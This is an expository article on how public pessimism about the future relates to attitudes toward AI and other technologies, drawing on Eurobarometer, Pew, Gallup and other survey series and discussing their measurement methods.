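# Public pessimism about the future and how it shapes attitudes toward AI and emerging technology

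## What pessimism and acceptance mean, and how surveys measure them

Public pessimism about the future is a widespread expectation that one's country, or the world, will get worse. It is common in rich countries. In spring 2026, 58% of EU citizens were pessimistic about the future of the world and 38% were optimistic, according to Europe Direct's *EU-wide survey* (2026), which summarizes polling for the European Parliament. Many people are also uneasy about artificial intelligence (AI). In one poll included in Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

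"Pessimism" and "acceptance" each cover several attitudes, and a person can hold one of them without the rest. Someone who expects decline could easily see a powerful new technology as one more thing that will speed it up, but whether pollsters find a link between pessimism and acceptance can depend on which attitudes they measure.

### Four kinds of outlook

Societal pessimism is the expectation that one's country or the world will get worse. Steenvoorden and van der Meer (2017), in *Continent of pessimism or continent of realism*, measured it with a question from the Eurobarometer, the EU's long-running series of opinion surveys. The question was whether things in the respondent's country were, on the whole, moving the right way or the wrong way. In 2012, 53% of EU citizens were pessimists by this measure. The question opens with the words "at the present time", so some people probably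 answer about the current government rather than the long run. Van Houwelingen (2016), in *Societal pessimism in Japan, the United States, and The Netherlands*, argues that pollsters should ask explicitly about change over time. The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) includes a question on whether the next twelve months will be better, worse or the same, but this covers only the short term.

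Personal pessimism concerns one's own life. The Scanlon Institute's *The glass half empty country* asked Australians how they expected their own lives to be in three to four years.

People tend to be more optimistic about their own lives than about their country or the world. In autumn 2025, 52% of EU citizens were pessimistic about the future of the world and 41% about their country's, yet 76% were optimistic about their own future and their family's, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens voice optimism for family futures but fear global instability*. Because 52% and 76% add up to 128%, at least 28% of respondents must have held both views. Pew Research Center (1997), an American polling organisation, found a similar gap decades earlier, classing 41% of Americans as optimists about the nation and 55% as optimists about their own lives. Steenvoorden and van der Meer cite two explanations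 from earlier writers: people tend to expect better than average for themselves, and news reports affect their view of society far more than their view of their own circumstances. Personal optimism can also fall. In 2025, fewer than six in ten Americans thought their future lives would be close to ideal, the lowest share in two decades of Gallup polling on the question, according to Semafor's *Fewer Americans think they'll live quality lives, poll finds* (2026).

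Technological optimism is the belief that new technologies in general will improve how people live. A simple way to measure it is to ask whether the overall influence of science and technology on society is positive or negative. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports that 83% of EU citizens chose positive in autumn 2024. A year later, 52% were pessimistic about the world. Unless opinion changed sharply between the two surveys, at least a third of Europeans think well of technology but are pessimistic about where the world is going.

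People's general approval of science and technology also doesn't determine their view of a particular technology. In the same 2024 survey, only 55% expected AI to have a positive effect on their way of life over the next 20 years, the lowest share for any technology on the list. More than a quarter of respondents therefore viewed science and technology as a whole positively but did not expect a positive effect from AI.

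People can expect a technology to affect society differently from how it affects them personally, a difference called the self-society gap. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked about AI's impact over 20 years, first on society and then on the respondent. For society, 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one.

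### Four meanings of acceptance

Acceptance can mean approving of a technology, being willing to use it, using it, or supporting policies that permit it. People who accept a technology in one of these senses may not accept it in another. In the Pew survey just described, 49% of American adults used an AI chatbot, three times the share who expected AI to be good for society, so at least a third of adults used one without expecting AI to benefit society. Willingness was low among those who did not use a chatbot, of whom 20% thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year and 67% thought it not too likely or not at all likely.

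The word "acceptance" causes the most confusion on policy, where support for controls can be mistaken for hostility to AI. In the EU, 84% of people think that robots and AI need careful management. Verian's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an analysis by the firm that carried out the surveys, reports that 48% support wider use of them outside the workplace and 43% oppose it. Many people evidently want both wider use of AI and strict control of it.

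Pollsters sometimes ask about approval and policy in one question. For the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), interviewers described synthetic biology, the attempt to build new organisms from genetic parts, and asked whether people approved of it. Some 36% approved as long as strict laws regulated it, and 3% approved without special laws. Another 21% disapproved except under very special circumstances, and 17% disapproved under any circumstances. Acceptance is therefore 39% if approval under strict laws counts, and 3% if it doesn't.

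### The index of optimism

Since 1991 Eurobarometer interviewers have read out a list of technologies and asked what each will do to people's way of life in the next 20 years. The Commission's 2010 report describes the possible answers as "will improve our way of life", "will have no effect" and "will make things worse". But interviewers that year used blander wording, asking whether each technology would have "a positive, a negative or no effect". They accepted "don't know" as an answer but did not offer it.

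To follow opinion over time, the Commission's researchers turned the answers into a single number:

index of optimism = 100 × (optimists − pessimists) ÷ (optimists + pessimists + "no effect")

The index runs from −100, if everyone with an opinion is a pessimist, to 100, if everyone with an opinion is an optimist. For biotechnology in 2010, 53% of people were optimists, 20% were pessimists and 7% expected no effect. Optimists led pessimists by 33 points, which is about 41% of the 80 points the three groups make up, so the index was about 41.

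| EU, 2010 | Positive | No effect | Negative | Don't know | Positive minus negative | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 53% | 7% | 20% | 20% | 33 | 41 |
| Nanotechnology | 41% | 9% | 10% | 40% | 31 | 52 |
| Nuclear energy | 39% | 10% | 39% | 13% | 0 | 0 |

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, shows how excluding "don't know" answers can change a ranking. Subtracting the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists puts biotechnology slightly ahead of nanotechnology, 33 to 31. The index, which excludes people with no opinion, puts nanotechnology well ahead, 52 to 41, even though far fewer people expected anything good from it. This is because 40% had no opinion on nanotechnology, so the index divides its 31-point difference by 60 instead of 100.

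Dropping the undecided means assuming they would split the same way as everyone else. That is a big assumption for nanotechnology, since 55% of Europeans had never heard of it before the interview. The index would have been −9 if all the undecided had come out against it and 71 if all had come out in favour. The European Commission defends the method because rates of "don't know" differ so much between countries that raw scores can mislead. That is a fair point, but the index then covers only people who have an opinion, and they may not be typical of the public when a technology is unfamiliar.

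A score of zero is also ambiguous. Nuclear energy scored zero because optimists and pessimists were equal in number, but a technology that everybody thought would have no effect would get the same score. The index can also fall when the number of optimists doesn't. Biotechnology's score fell this way between 2005 and 2010, as people moved from "no effect" to "worse".

In 2024, Verian found that 55% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect and 35% a negative one. The remaining 10% either expected no effect or did not know, so the index is between 20 and 22, about half of biotechnology's score in 2010. The comparison is rough because the 2024 survey also offered "very positive" as an answer, which the 2010 survey did not.

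### Counting hopes and fears separately

The 2010 report's second measure scores respondents rather than technologies. For each respondent, the researchers counted how many of eight technologies, from solar power to brain enhancement, the person expected to have a good effect and how many a bad one. The EU averages were 4.9 good and 1.1 bad, so the average respondent gave neither answer for two of the eight.

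Optimism and pessimism are partly separate attitudes. The correlation between people's optimism and pessimism counts was −0.44, whereas it would be −1 if the two were simply opposites. Squaring −0.44 gives about 0.19, so either count accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. For example, someone who rates four technologies good and four bad has the same optimism score as someone who rates four good and is neutral about the rest, but the first person is more worried.

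Even a correlation of −0.44 probably overstates how opposed the two counts are. Nobody can put the same technology on both lists, so the counting itself produces some negative correlation. If people had answered each of the eight questions at random, in the same proportions as the EU as a whole, the two counts would still have correlated at about −0.48. On the other hand, people who often say "don't know" score low on both counts, which makes the correlation less negative. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Europeans divide into lovers and haters of technology. The Commission's researchers call these measures "rather crude" and do not claim that the eight technologies represent innovation in general. Solar and wind power, which more than four in five people liked, raise almost everybody's score.

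### Who answers, and what they can choose from

Roser's collection of American polls shows how much results depend on the answers offered. When Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 37% chose that answer and 9% were mainly excited. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The positive share was nearly four times as high in the Quinnipiac poll, though the negative share was about the same. The questions differ in other ways too, but many people with mild views clearly choose a middle option when they can.

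Differences in answer options make European and American results hard to compare. When asked about the next 20 years, 55% of Europeans and 16% of Americans expected good from AI, but 44% of the Americans chose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". The figures therefore don't show that Europeans are more than three times as keen on AI.

The choice of respondents matters just as much. In a probability sample, researchers pick people at random, in the United States usually by drawing home addresses and writing to them. In an opt-in sample, people sign themselves up, often through an advertisement or for a reward. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind, almost 30,000 people in all, who answered the same questionnaire in 2021. Checked against 28 facts from official sources, the probability samples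 were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For people under 30, the average opt-in error was 11.2 points. Much of this error seems to come from people who click "yes" to everything. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a probability sample, 3% did.

Surveys that select people at random can also be unrepresentative. The Pew Research Center's probability samples all overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who take part in surveys also tend to vote. Pew reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for its February 2026 survey on AI, counting everyone who refused or dropped out along the way. The published margin of error, 1.6 points, covers only chance variation in who was selected. Researchers now also disagree about the threat from AI-written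 answers in online surveys, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think the alarm has gone too far.

A poor sample may distort figures on attitudes to AI less than figures on its use. *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the German social science institute GESIS, compares people who joined a 2023 panel through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram with people from a random sample. Regular use of ChatGPT was twice as common in the self-selected group. On average, the two groups' answers about use differed by 37% in relative terms, compared with 15% for opinions about AI. That makes sense, because people who click on advertisements are online a lot, which does not determine what they think of AI.

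### Why a correlation does not settle the cause

Even a perfect survey showing that people who are pessimistic about their country also reject AI would not establish why. Pessimism might cause the rejection, but people who expect AI to wreck the job market also have reason to be pessimistic about their country. A third factor might also cause both. Steenvoorden and van der Meer examined 13 Eurobarometer surveys in 23 EU countries between 2006 and 2012. They found that corruption and changes of government mainly explained why some countries were more pessimistic than others, while economic growth and unemployment mainly explained changes within a country. High unemployment could make people pessimistic about their country and, separately, afraid of labour-saving machines.

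People who trust the regulators of a risky technology are more willing to accept it, but this doesn't show that trust causes acceptance. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, tested whether it does, using three sets of British data on genetically modified (GM) food. They concluded that trust looked more like an expression of how acceptable people already found GM food. A general good or bad feeling about GM food lay behind much of what people said about its risks, benefits and acceptability, and about their trust in regulators.

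The same doubt applies to a finding in the Commission's 2010 report that support for nanotechnology was more strongly associated with believing it was safe than with beliefs about its benefits or fairness. People may have opposed nanotechnology because they judged it unsafe, or they may have called it unsafe because they disliked the sound of it. The second explanation is plausible because most people had never heard of nanotechnology.

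Researchers can learn more by interviewing the same people repeatedly to see which attitude changes first. National totals cannot show who has become more pessimistic, or why, as the Scanlon Institute points out. Researchers can also run an experiment, for instance by giving a warning about AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If the two halves later differ by more than chance would produce, the warning caused the difference, though the effect may fade within days.

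Pessimism and unease about AI may be linked in several ways, and more than one may be real. People who are gloomy about the future may be gloomy about any new technology. Dystopian stories and expert warnings may worsen people's view of AI directly, whatever they think of their country. Unease may instead come from corporate distrust (the belief that companies will act dishonestly or against the public's interest) and a suspicion that the gains will go to somebody else, in which case people object more to AI's owners than to the technology. Bad government and hard times may contribute to both pessimism and unease about AI, or worry about AI may make the future look worse. It is also unclear how much these attitudes affect whether people use AI, what laws they demand, and whether they would accept human enhancement, meaning technology that raises healthy people's abilities above their normal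 level.

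## How expectations of the future and of technology have changed

Commentators often claim that people in rich countries have lost faith in technology. ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, writes that Americans were long thought to be the world's greatest technological optimists but "have become less optimistic and more fearful". Its evidence is a comparison between countries, which can't show that American opinion has changed. In that comparison, 12.6% of Americans completely agree that science and technology are making life healthier, easier and more comfortable, compared with 23% of Chinese people and 25% of Swedes. These figures also leave out people who agree, but not completely.

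To test the claim, we need questions that pollsters have repeated over many years, and we must separate expectations of society from expectations of technology. Americans are much gloomier about their country than they were in the late 1990s, but their view of science and technology in general has changed far less. In Europe, the large swings in opinion have mostly concerned particular technologies.

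### Americans and their country's future

Pew Research Center's *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role*, a survey of 1,546 adults in spring 1999, found that 70% of Americans were optimistic about their country's next 50 years and 81% about their own and their family's. Nearly two-thirds also expected a serious terrorist attack on the United States in that time, and 37% thought the country would probably fight in a nuclear war. Of that 37%, 61% were still optimistic about the nation's future, so optimism in a survey like this seems to reflect people's mood more than their predictions.

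The Pew Research Center has asked similar questions since, and *The Nation, The Economy and Social Trends* (2010) and *The American People Are in a Sour Mood* (2026) report the results.

| Share of US adults | 1999 | 2010 | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about the country's future | 70% | 61% | – | – | 48% |
| Expect a stronger economy by about 2050 | 64% | 56% | 38% | 32% | 43% |
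| Expect better race relations by about 2050 | 68% | 68% | 51% | – | 50% |

All three measures fell, especially steeply between 2010 and 2018. Expectations for the economy recovered by 11 points between 2023 and 2026. Some of the long-run fall may come from Pew's switch from telephone interviews to mainly online surveys, where people may find it easier to admit they are pessimistic.

The starting point matters too, because Americans were unusually cheerful in 1999. Pew has asked since 1991 whether people are satisfied with the way things are going in the country. In January 1992, 28% were. The share peaked at 59% in February 1998 and fell to 11% in October 2008, during the financial crisis. It was 29% in January 2026, so a comparison starting in January 1992 shows no decline.

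By the end of 2013, most Americans expected life in their country to get worse. PBS NewsHour's *Most Americans have a gloomy outlook for life in 2050* (2014) reported a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. Asked what American life would be like in 2050, 54% expected it to go downhill, 23% expected it to improve and 21% expected little change. The 23% isn't directly comparable with the 70% of 1999, because the questions differed and a person can be optimistic about a country while expecting life there to stay about the same. A closer match is a CBS News poll from the end of the 1990s, in which 44% expected life in the next hundred years to be better than it was then. By that comparison, optimism roughly halved.

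Recent polls disagree just as much. In December 2025, 28% of Americans were optimistic about what the country would be like in 50 years, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say the country's best years are behind us*. In April 2026, 48% told Pew they were optimistic about the country's future. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer options, since 27% chose a neutral answer in December, while almost everyone picked a side in April. Similarly, 40% told Pew in December that the country's best years were ahead, but Marist Poll's *America 250* (2026) found that a majority in June thought its best days were still to come.

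Party loyalty also affects these answers. At the start of 2024, 43% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats expected the coming year to be better than the last. A year later, as Donald Trump returned to the presidency, 89% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats did. The national figure was 55% both times. Because the two parties' swings largely cancel out, a change of president is a poor explanation for the long fall since 1999, but it can easily distort a poll that reports only one party or age group.

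Expectations for people's own lives have fallen as well. Gallup asks Americans to rate the life they expect to have in about five years on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). Gallup's *American Optimism Slumps to Record Low* reports that 59.2% had high expectations in 2025, down from 68.3% in 2020. Most of the drop came between 2021 and 2023, when inflation was high, and Gallup suggests that rising prices were one cause. Between 2021 and 2024, the share fell by about five points each among Republicans, Democrats and independents, which fits that explanation better than a political one. In 2025, however, it fell another 7.6 points among Democrats and hardly changed among Republicans.

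### Whether the next generation will be better off

Questions about children's prospects show the clearest decline. In 1999, 55% of Americans thought the country's children would grow up better off than their parents, and 36% thought they would be worse off. The optimistic share had been 38% three years earlier, so 1999 was a high point here too. By 2022 it was 27%, and 72% expected children to be financially worse off, according to Money. The later question was specifically about finances, but a small change in wording is unlikely to explain why the optimistic share fell by half.

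WTOP's *Majorities in wealthy countries say children will be financially worse off* (2021) reported that, in a Pew survey of 17 rich economies, a median of 64% expected children to be worse off than their parents. France and Japan were the most pessimistic, at 77%. Pew Research Center's *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World* put the median at 70% across 19 countries in 2022 and 57% across 36 countries in spring 2024. The lower 2024 figure doesn't show that the world became more optimistic, because that survey included Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and the Philippines, where at least seven in ten people expected children to do better than their parents. Pessimism remained the norm in rich countries, and it had grown since before the pandemic in 15 of the countries surveyed. In Germany, the pessimistic share rose from 42% in 2019 to 61%.

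These answers may partly reflect what people think of their government. In Hungary, 57% of people who did not support the governing party expected children to be worse off, compared with 20% of its supporters. Pessimism was also more common among people who were unhappy with the economy, inequality or how democracy was working. Age and income made little difference in most countries.

The bleakest recent numbers come from the Trust Barometer, an annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman. Edelman (2026) interviewed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries, about 1,200 in each, in October and November 2025. Only 32% thought the next generation would be better off. The figure was 21% in the United States (down nine points in a year), 16% in Canada, 8% in Germany (down six points) and 6% in France. *Trust Amid Insularity* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the biggest falls were in India and China,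 at 13 points each. If those falls are real, pessimism is spreading beyond the rich countries.

Edelman conducted all its interviews online. In poorer countries, online samples tend to be richer and more urban than the population, so the Indian fall may not describe Indians in general. In France, some of the 94% who did not choose "better off" may expect no change or have no opinion, rather than expect decline. *Americans Expect Children To Be Worse Off Financially Than Their Parents* (Draeger, 2025) shows how large that group can be, using a December 2025 poll by The Economist and YouGov that offered "about the same" as an answer. In that poll, 14% of Americans said that children would be better off, 18% about the same and 51% worse off. Still, Edelman's French and German figures are low enough, and broadly consistent enough with Pew's, that the pessimism itself is hard to doubt.

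### American attitudes to science and technology since 1957

Long-running American surveys of attitudes to science can help test whether faith in technology collapsed along with faith in the country. They go back to 1957, when Robert Davis and colleagues at the University of Michigan interviewed the public for the National Association of Science Writers. According to The Michigan Daily's *Americans View Science Favorably*, Davis found that most Americans thought science made life easier, and also that it "makes our way of life change too fast". A majority worried about atomic war and other dangers. Much of today's unease already existed in the 1950s, which people often remember as a golden age of confidence in science.

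*Citizen attitudes toward science and technology, 1957–2020* (Miller, Laspra and colleagues, 2024) combined 63 years of surveys and measured hopes and fears separately. Appreciation of the benefits of science and technology stayed high throughout, and apprehension about the dangers stayed fairly low, according to the University of Michigan's *Americans' trust in scientific expertise survived polarization, Trump attacks on science* (2024).

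Answers to the individual questions have been similarly stable. In six National Science Foundation surveys between 1983 and 1995, 84% to 87% of Americans agreed that science and technology were making their lives "healthier, easier, and more comfortable", according to figures collected by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). ITIF relies on the same statement, but these figures count everyone who agreed with it. NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science, reports that between 1979 and 2018 a clear majority also said the benefits of scientific research outweighed the harm.

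The agency found that from 1992 to 2022, most Americans agreed that science and technology would create more opportunities for the next generation. But in 2022, 72% told Pew that children would be worse off financially than their parents. Many people must have believed both things, presumably because they expected something other than science, such as prices or politics, to hold children back.

Other polls show the same contrast. AP-NORC found that only 23% of people expected American life to improve. A few months later, a Pew poll of 1,001 adults found that 59% expected technology to make life better over the next 50 years and 30% expected it to make life worse, according to Government Technology's *Does America Want a Technology Revolution?*. In the AP-NORC poll, people who thought life had got worse between 1972 and 2013 tended to blame politics, the economy, moral values or changes in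 the family, while those who thought it had improved were more likely to mention computers and technology.

By the end of the 2010s, Americans were gloomy about the economy, politics and the environment in 2050. Pew Research Center's *Looking to the Future, Public Sees an America in Decline* (2019) says they had "little confidence" in government's ability to deal with these problems. Yet SSTI's *Americans vision of the future bleak; science holds hope* reports that 87% thought science and technology would help to solve them. In 1999, 89% had said that science and technology would play a major role in making things better. Enthusiasm may have cooled since then, because the 87% includes people who expected only a "somewhat positive" effect. But any fall was much smaller than the fall in confidence in the economy, unless the change of wording hid a very large drop.

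Americans have objected to particular inventions even while being optimistic about technology in general. In the 2014 poll, 66% thought it would be a change for the worse if parents could alter their children's DNA, 65% said the same of robots becoming the main carers for old people, and 63% said so of drones flying in most US airspace. People who object to a new technology today may therefore be as optimistic about technology in general as people were a decade ago.

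There are some signs that Americans' views of science have become less positive. The share who say that science has made life easier for most people fell from 83% in an earlier Pew Research Center survey to 79% in Pew Research Center (2015). Confidence in scientists has fallen further. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public's best interests fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73%, then recovered slightly to 76% in October 2024. The fall was largely among Republicans. Republicans have also become less likely to say that science has had a mostly positive effect on society, while Democrats' views have barely changed, according to IFLScience's *Americans divided over belief that US science is losing ground*. This looks more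 like a political dispute that grew during the pandemic than a national turn against technology.

The share of Americans who agree that science makes our way of life change too fast fell from 41% in 1998 to 29% in 2025, according to NORC's *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025). Two readings 27 years apart don't show what happened in between, but the decline is the opposite of what a general loss of faith would produce.

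### The fall and recovery of European optimism about biotechnology

Optimism about a single technology can collapse, as it did for biotechnology in Europe in the 1990s. The European Commission tracked the decline with an index of optimism.

| Index for biotechnology | 1991 | 1993 | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 53 | 47 | 26 | 5 | 17 | 50 | 50 |
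| Greece | 70 | 47 | 22 | −33 | 12 | 19 | 35 |
| Denmark | 26 | 28 | 17 | −1 | 23 | 56 | 45 |
| Germany | 42 | 17 | 17 | 23 | 24 | 33 | 12 |
| Netherlands | 38 | 20 | 29 | 39 | 39 | 47 | 31 |
| Spain | 82 | 78 | 67 | 61 | 71 | 75 | 74 |

Between 1991 and 1999, the index fell in ten of the twelve countries with scores for both years. In Britain, optimists had outnumbered pessimists by a wide margin, but by 1999 the two groups were almost equal. In Greece, pessimists now clearly outnumbered optimists. The index then rose between 1999 and 2005 in all 14 countries with a 1999 score. Britain returned to 50 and was at the same level in 2010, while Greece rose to 35, half its initial score.

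The Commission's researchers describe the 1990s as a "crisis of confidence" in technology and regulation, which they blame on BSE (mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle), contaminated blood and other apparent failures by regulators. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in March 1996 they announced that people had probably caught a deadly brain disease from it. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering. But the first large shipments of GM soya reached Europe later that year, and people who had just learned to distrust official assurances about beef now heard similar ones about GM food. The dispute over GM food also connected biotechnology, until then a fairly abstract idea, to what people ate.

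This explanation fits Britain reasonably well, since the index there fell only six points by 1993 and another 42 by 1999, but it fits Germany badly. The German index fell from 42 to 17 between 1991 and 1993, before either event, and rose slightly during the crisis years. The Greek index had also fallen 23 points by 1993, although its steepest fall came after 1996. Dutch optimism nearly doubled between 1993 and 1999. BSE and GM food probably made things much worse in several countries, but something else had already begun to lower optimism in some of them, and the surveys don't show what.

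Growing acceptance of GM food doesn't explain the recovery either. Support for it drifted downwards between 1996 and 2010, by which time opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. Meanwhile, 68% of Europeans approved of stem cell research and 64% of gene therapy, most of them on condition that regulators monitored it closely. Perhaps "biotechnology" made people think of food in 1999 and of medicine in 2005. That would explain why optimism could return while GM food stayed unpopular, though the index question doesn't measure what people have in mind. Trust in governments and in the biotechnology industry also recovered, which may have helped. But Poortinga and Pidgeon's work on GM food suggests that people may also say they trust regulators because they have stopped worrying about the technology.

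Some Europeans also objected to one kind of biotechnology without opposing all of it. Only 33% supported growing apples with resistance genes from other species or organisms, but 55% supported it if the genes came from apples or from plants that breeders could cross with apples anyway.

So optimism about a technology can recover after a collapse without the public dropping its original objections. But in 2010 the index was still below its 1991 level in ten of the twelve countries, and it had slipped again in most of Europe since 2005. Part of this decline may be due to a change in wording. Until 2005 the survey used "biotechnology" for half the respondents and "genetic engineering" for the other half, while in 2010 it used both terms together for everyone.

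Steady optimism about computers is the best evidence that Europeans had not turned against technology as a whole. Its index stayed at around 80 throughout, even when biotechnology's collapsed. Between 2005 and 2010, optimism fell for biotechnology and nanotechnology but rose for wind, solar and nuclear power. The share of people who thought nuclear energy would improve life rose from 32% to 39%. The Commission's researchers call the rise in optimism about energy the "Copenhagen effect", after the host city of the 2009 climate summit, and suggest that news about climate change had made low-carbon energy more attractive.

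### Europe between 2021 and 2024

The latest European figures suggest that attitudes toward science and technology in general have become somewhat less positive. According to the European Commission, the share of EU citizens who saw the overall influence of science and technology as positive fell by three percentage points between 2021 and 2024, to 83%, while the share who saw it as negative rose by three points, to 14%. The share who agreed that science makes our ways of life change too fast rose by six points, to 63%, and the share who thought that applications of science and technology could threaten human rights rose by four points, to 56%. Europeans have therefore moved in the opposite direction from Americans on the pace of change, and they were already much more likely to say it was too fast.

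The comparison with 2021 is less reliable because the interview method changed. Because of the pandemic, interviewers in many countries could not visit people at home in 2021, so respondents filled in the questionnaire online. The method differs completely between the two surveys in ten EU countries and partly in another five. Those 15 countries hold only about a fifth of the EU's population and do not include Germany, France, Italy, Spain or Poland. For the change in method alone to raise the EU average by six points, agreement in those countries would have had to rise by nearly 30 points, which is hard to believe. A three-point change would require a shift of about 14 points. That is also large, but the fall from 86% to 83% is too small to support a firm conclusion.

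Views of individual technologies changed more, and not all in the same direction. The share of people expecting vaccines and the fight against infectious diseases to have a positive effect over the next 20 years fell by nine points to 77%. Governments were vaccinating their populations against COVID-19 in 2021, so hopes may have been unusually high then, as Americans' hopes for their country were in 1999. Optimism about information and communication technology fell by three points to 79%, and optimism about AI also fell, while optimism about nuclear energy rose by ten points.

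People's expectations for their countries and their children's lives have declined broadly, but the evidence does not suggest a general loss of faith in technology. Support for nuclear energy has not fallen, and American opinion of science has stayed favourable for decades. Instead, attitudes seem to have cooled modestly in Europe, Americans have divided along party lines over scientists, and opinion of particular technologies has risen and fallen sharply. Technology does contribute to the pessimism. In Research!America's *Why do you think today's children in America will grow up worse*, from early 2024, 41% of respondents chose new technologies such as AI as a reason, while 65% chose social and political divisions and 65% chose a weakening economy.

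## How attitudes to AI have shifted

Americans became much more worried about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, and the overall level of worry has hardly changed since. But people under 30 and Democrats have kept growing more worried, while Republicans and people in their fifties and early sixties have become less worried. Europeans have also grown less optimistic, though in 2024 a majority still expected AI to do good.

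### Before chatbots

Pew's regular question on AI goes back only to 2021. For earlier decades, researchers have used newspaper coverage and surveys about robots.

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used New York Times coverage as a stand-in for public opinion. They searched more than three million articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its outlook on AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and fears from a list appeared in it.

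Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over a thirty-year period. Coverage declined after 1987, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and reached its low point in 1995. It increased sharply from late 2009, and both optimistic and pessimistic articles became more common.

The specific fears journalists wrote about changed more than the balance of hope and fear. In the early years, they wrote more often that AI was making too little progress, so pessimism about AI partly meant doubting that it would work. Later they wrote more often about people losing control of it, and the share of AI articles that raised this fear more than tripled from its 1980s level. But that increase is based on little data. The workers labelling the articles found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and a mention counted even if only one worker ticked it.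 When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticks were wrong.

Newspaper readers may also feel differently from the people who write for them, and newspaper coverage seems to have become gloomier since. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a later study of headlines, which found that coverage of AI increased and became more negative after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

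European opinion of robots fell between 2012 and 2017. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed 80,396 face-to-face Eurobarometer interviews from 27 countries, conducted in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Interviewers began with a fairly flattering description of a robot as a machine that could help on a factory floor, clean the house or search for survivors after a disaster. On a scale from 0 to 9, Europeans' general view of robots slipped from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017. The total fall is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, a person with average views in 2017 would have been less keen on robots than 58% of Europeans in 2012. The decline was modest, and the average remained on the positive side of the scale.

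Europeans' comfort with having a robot help them at work fell much more. On a scale from 0 to 9, it averaged 5.09 in 2012, 5.00 in 2014 and 4.17 in 2017, so nearly all of the fall came after 2014 and took the average below the midpoint. Comfort with robot surgery rose slightly, from 2.90 to 3.19, and comfort with driverless cars also edged up between 2014 and 2017. Robot help at work remained the most popular of these uses, despite having the largest fall.

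### The American jump in 2023

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the whole series of results.

| Share of US adults | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2026 |
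|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern has risen by 15 points since 2021, and 14 of them came between December 2022 and August 2023. The December interviews began less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when most people had probably not tried it. Since the summer of 2023, concern has stayed between 50% and 52%. The margin of error in the latest survey is 1.8 points, so these small movements may be due to chance.

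Most of the newly concerned seem to have had mixed feelings before. As concern jumped, the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by five. National totals don't show how individuals changed their views, however, and some excited people may have moved to the middle as others left it.

Pew changed the wording of its question after the first survey. The 2021 version explained that "artificial intelligence computer programs" learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures, and then asked about the increased use of these programs (Pew Research Center, 2026). Since 2022 the question has left out the explanation and referred simply to "artificial intelligence (AI)". The earlier wording sounds friendlier, but concern rose by only one point when Pew dropped it. The jump in concern came later, between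 two surveys that used the same question. Pew also began to include some telephone interviews after June 2024, and the results show no break at that point either.

### Young adults and people over 50

The same data by age look far less stable.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
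| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. By 2026 it had risen another 13 points among adults under 30 but fallen 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. These changes largely cancel out, so the national figure shows little change. People aged 50 to 64 were 17 points more likely than the under-30s to be mainly concerned in 2023, but eight points less likely by 2026.

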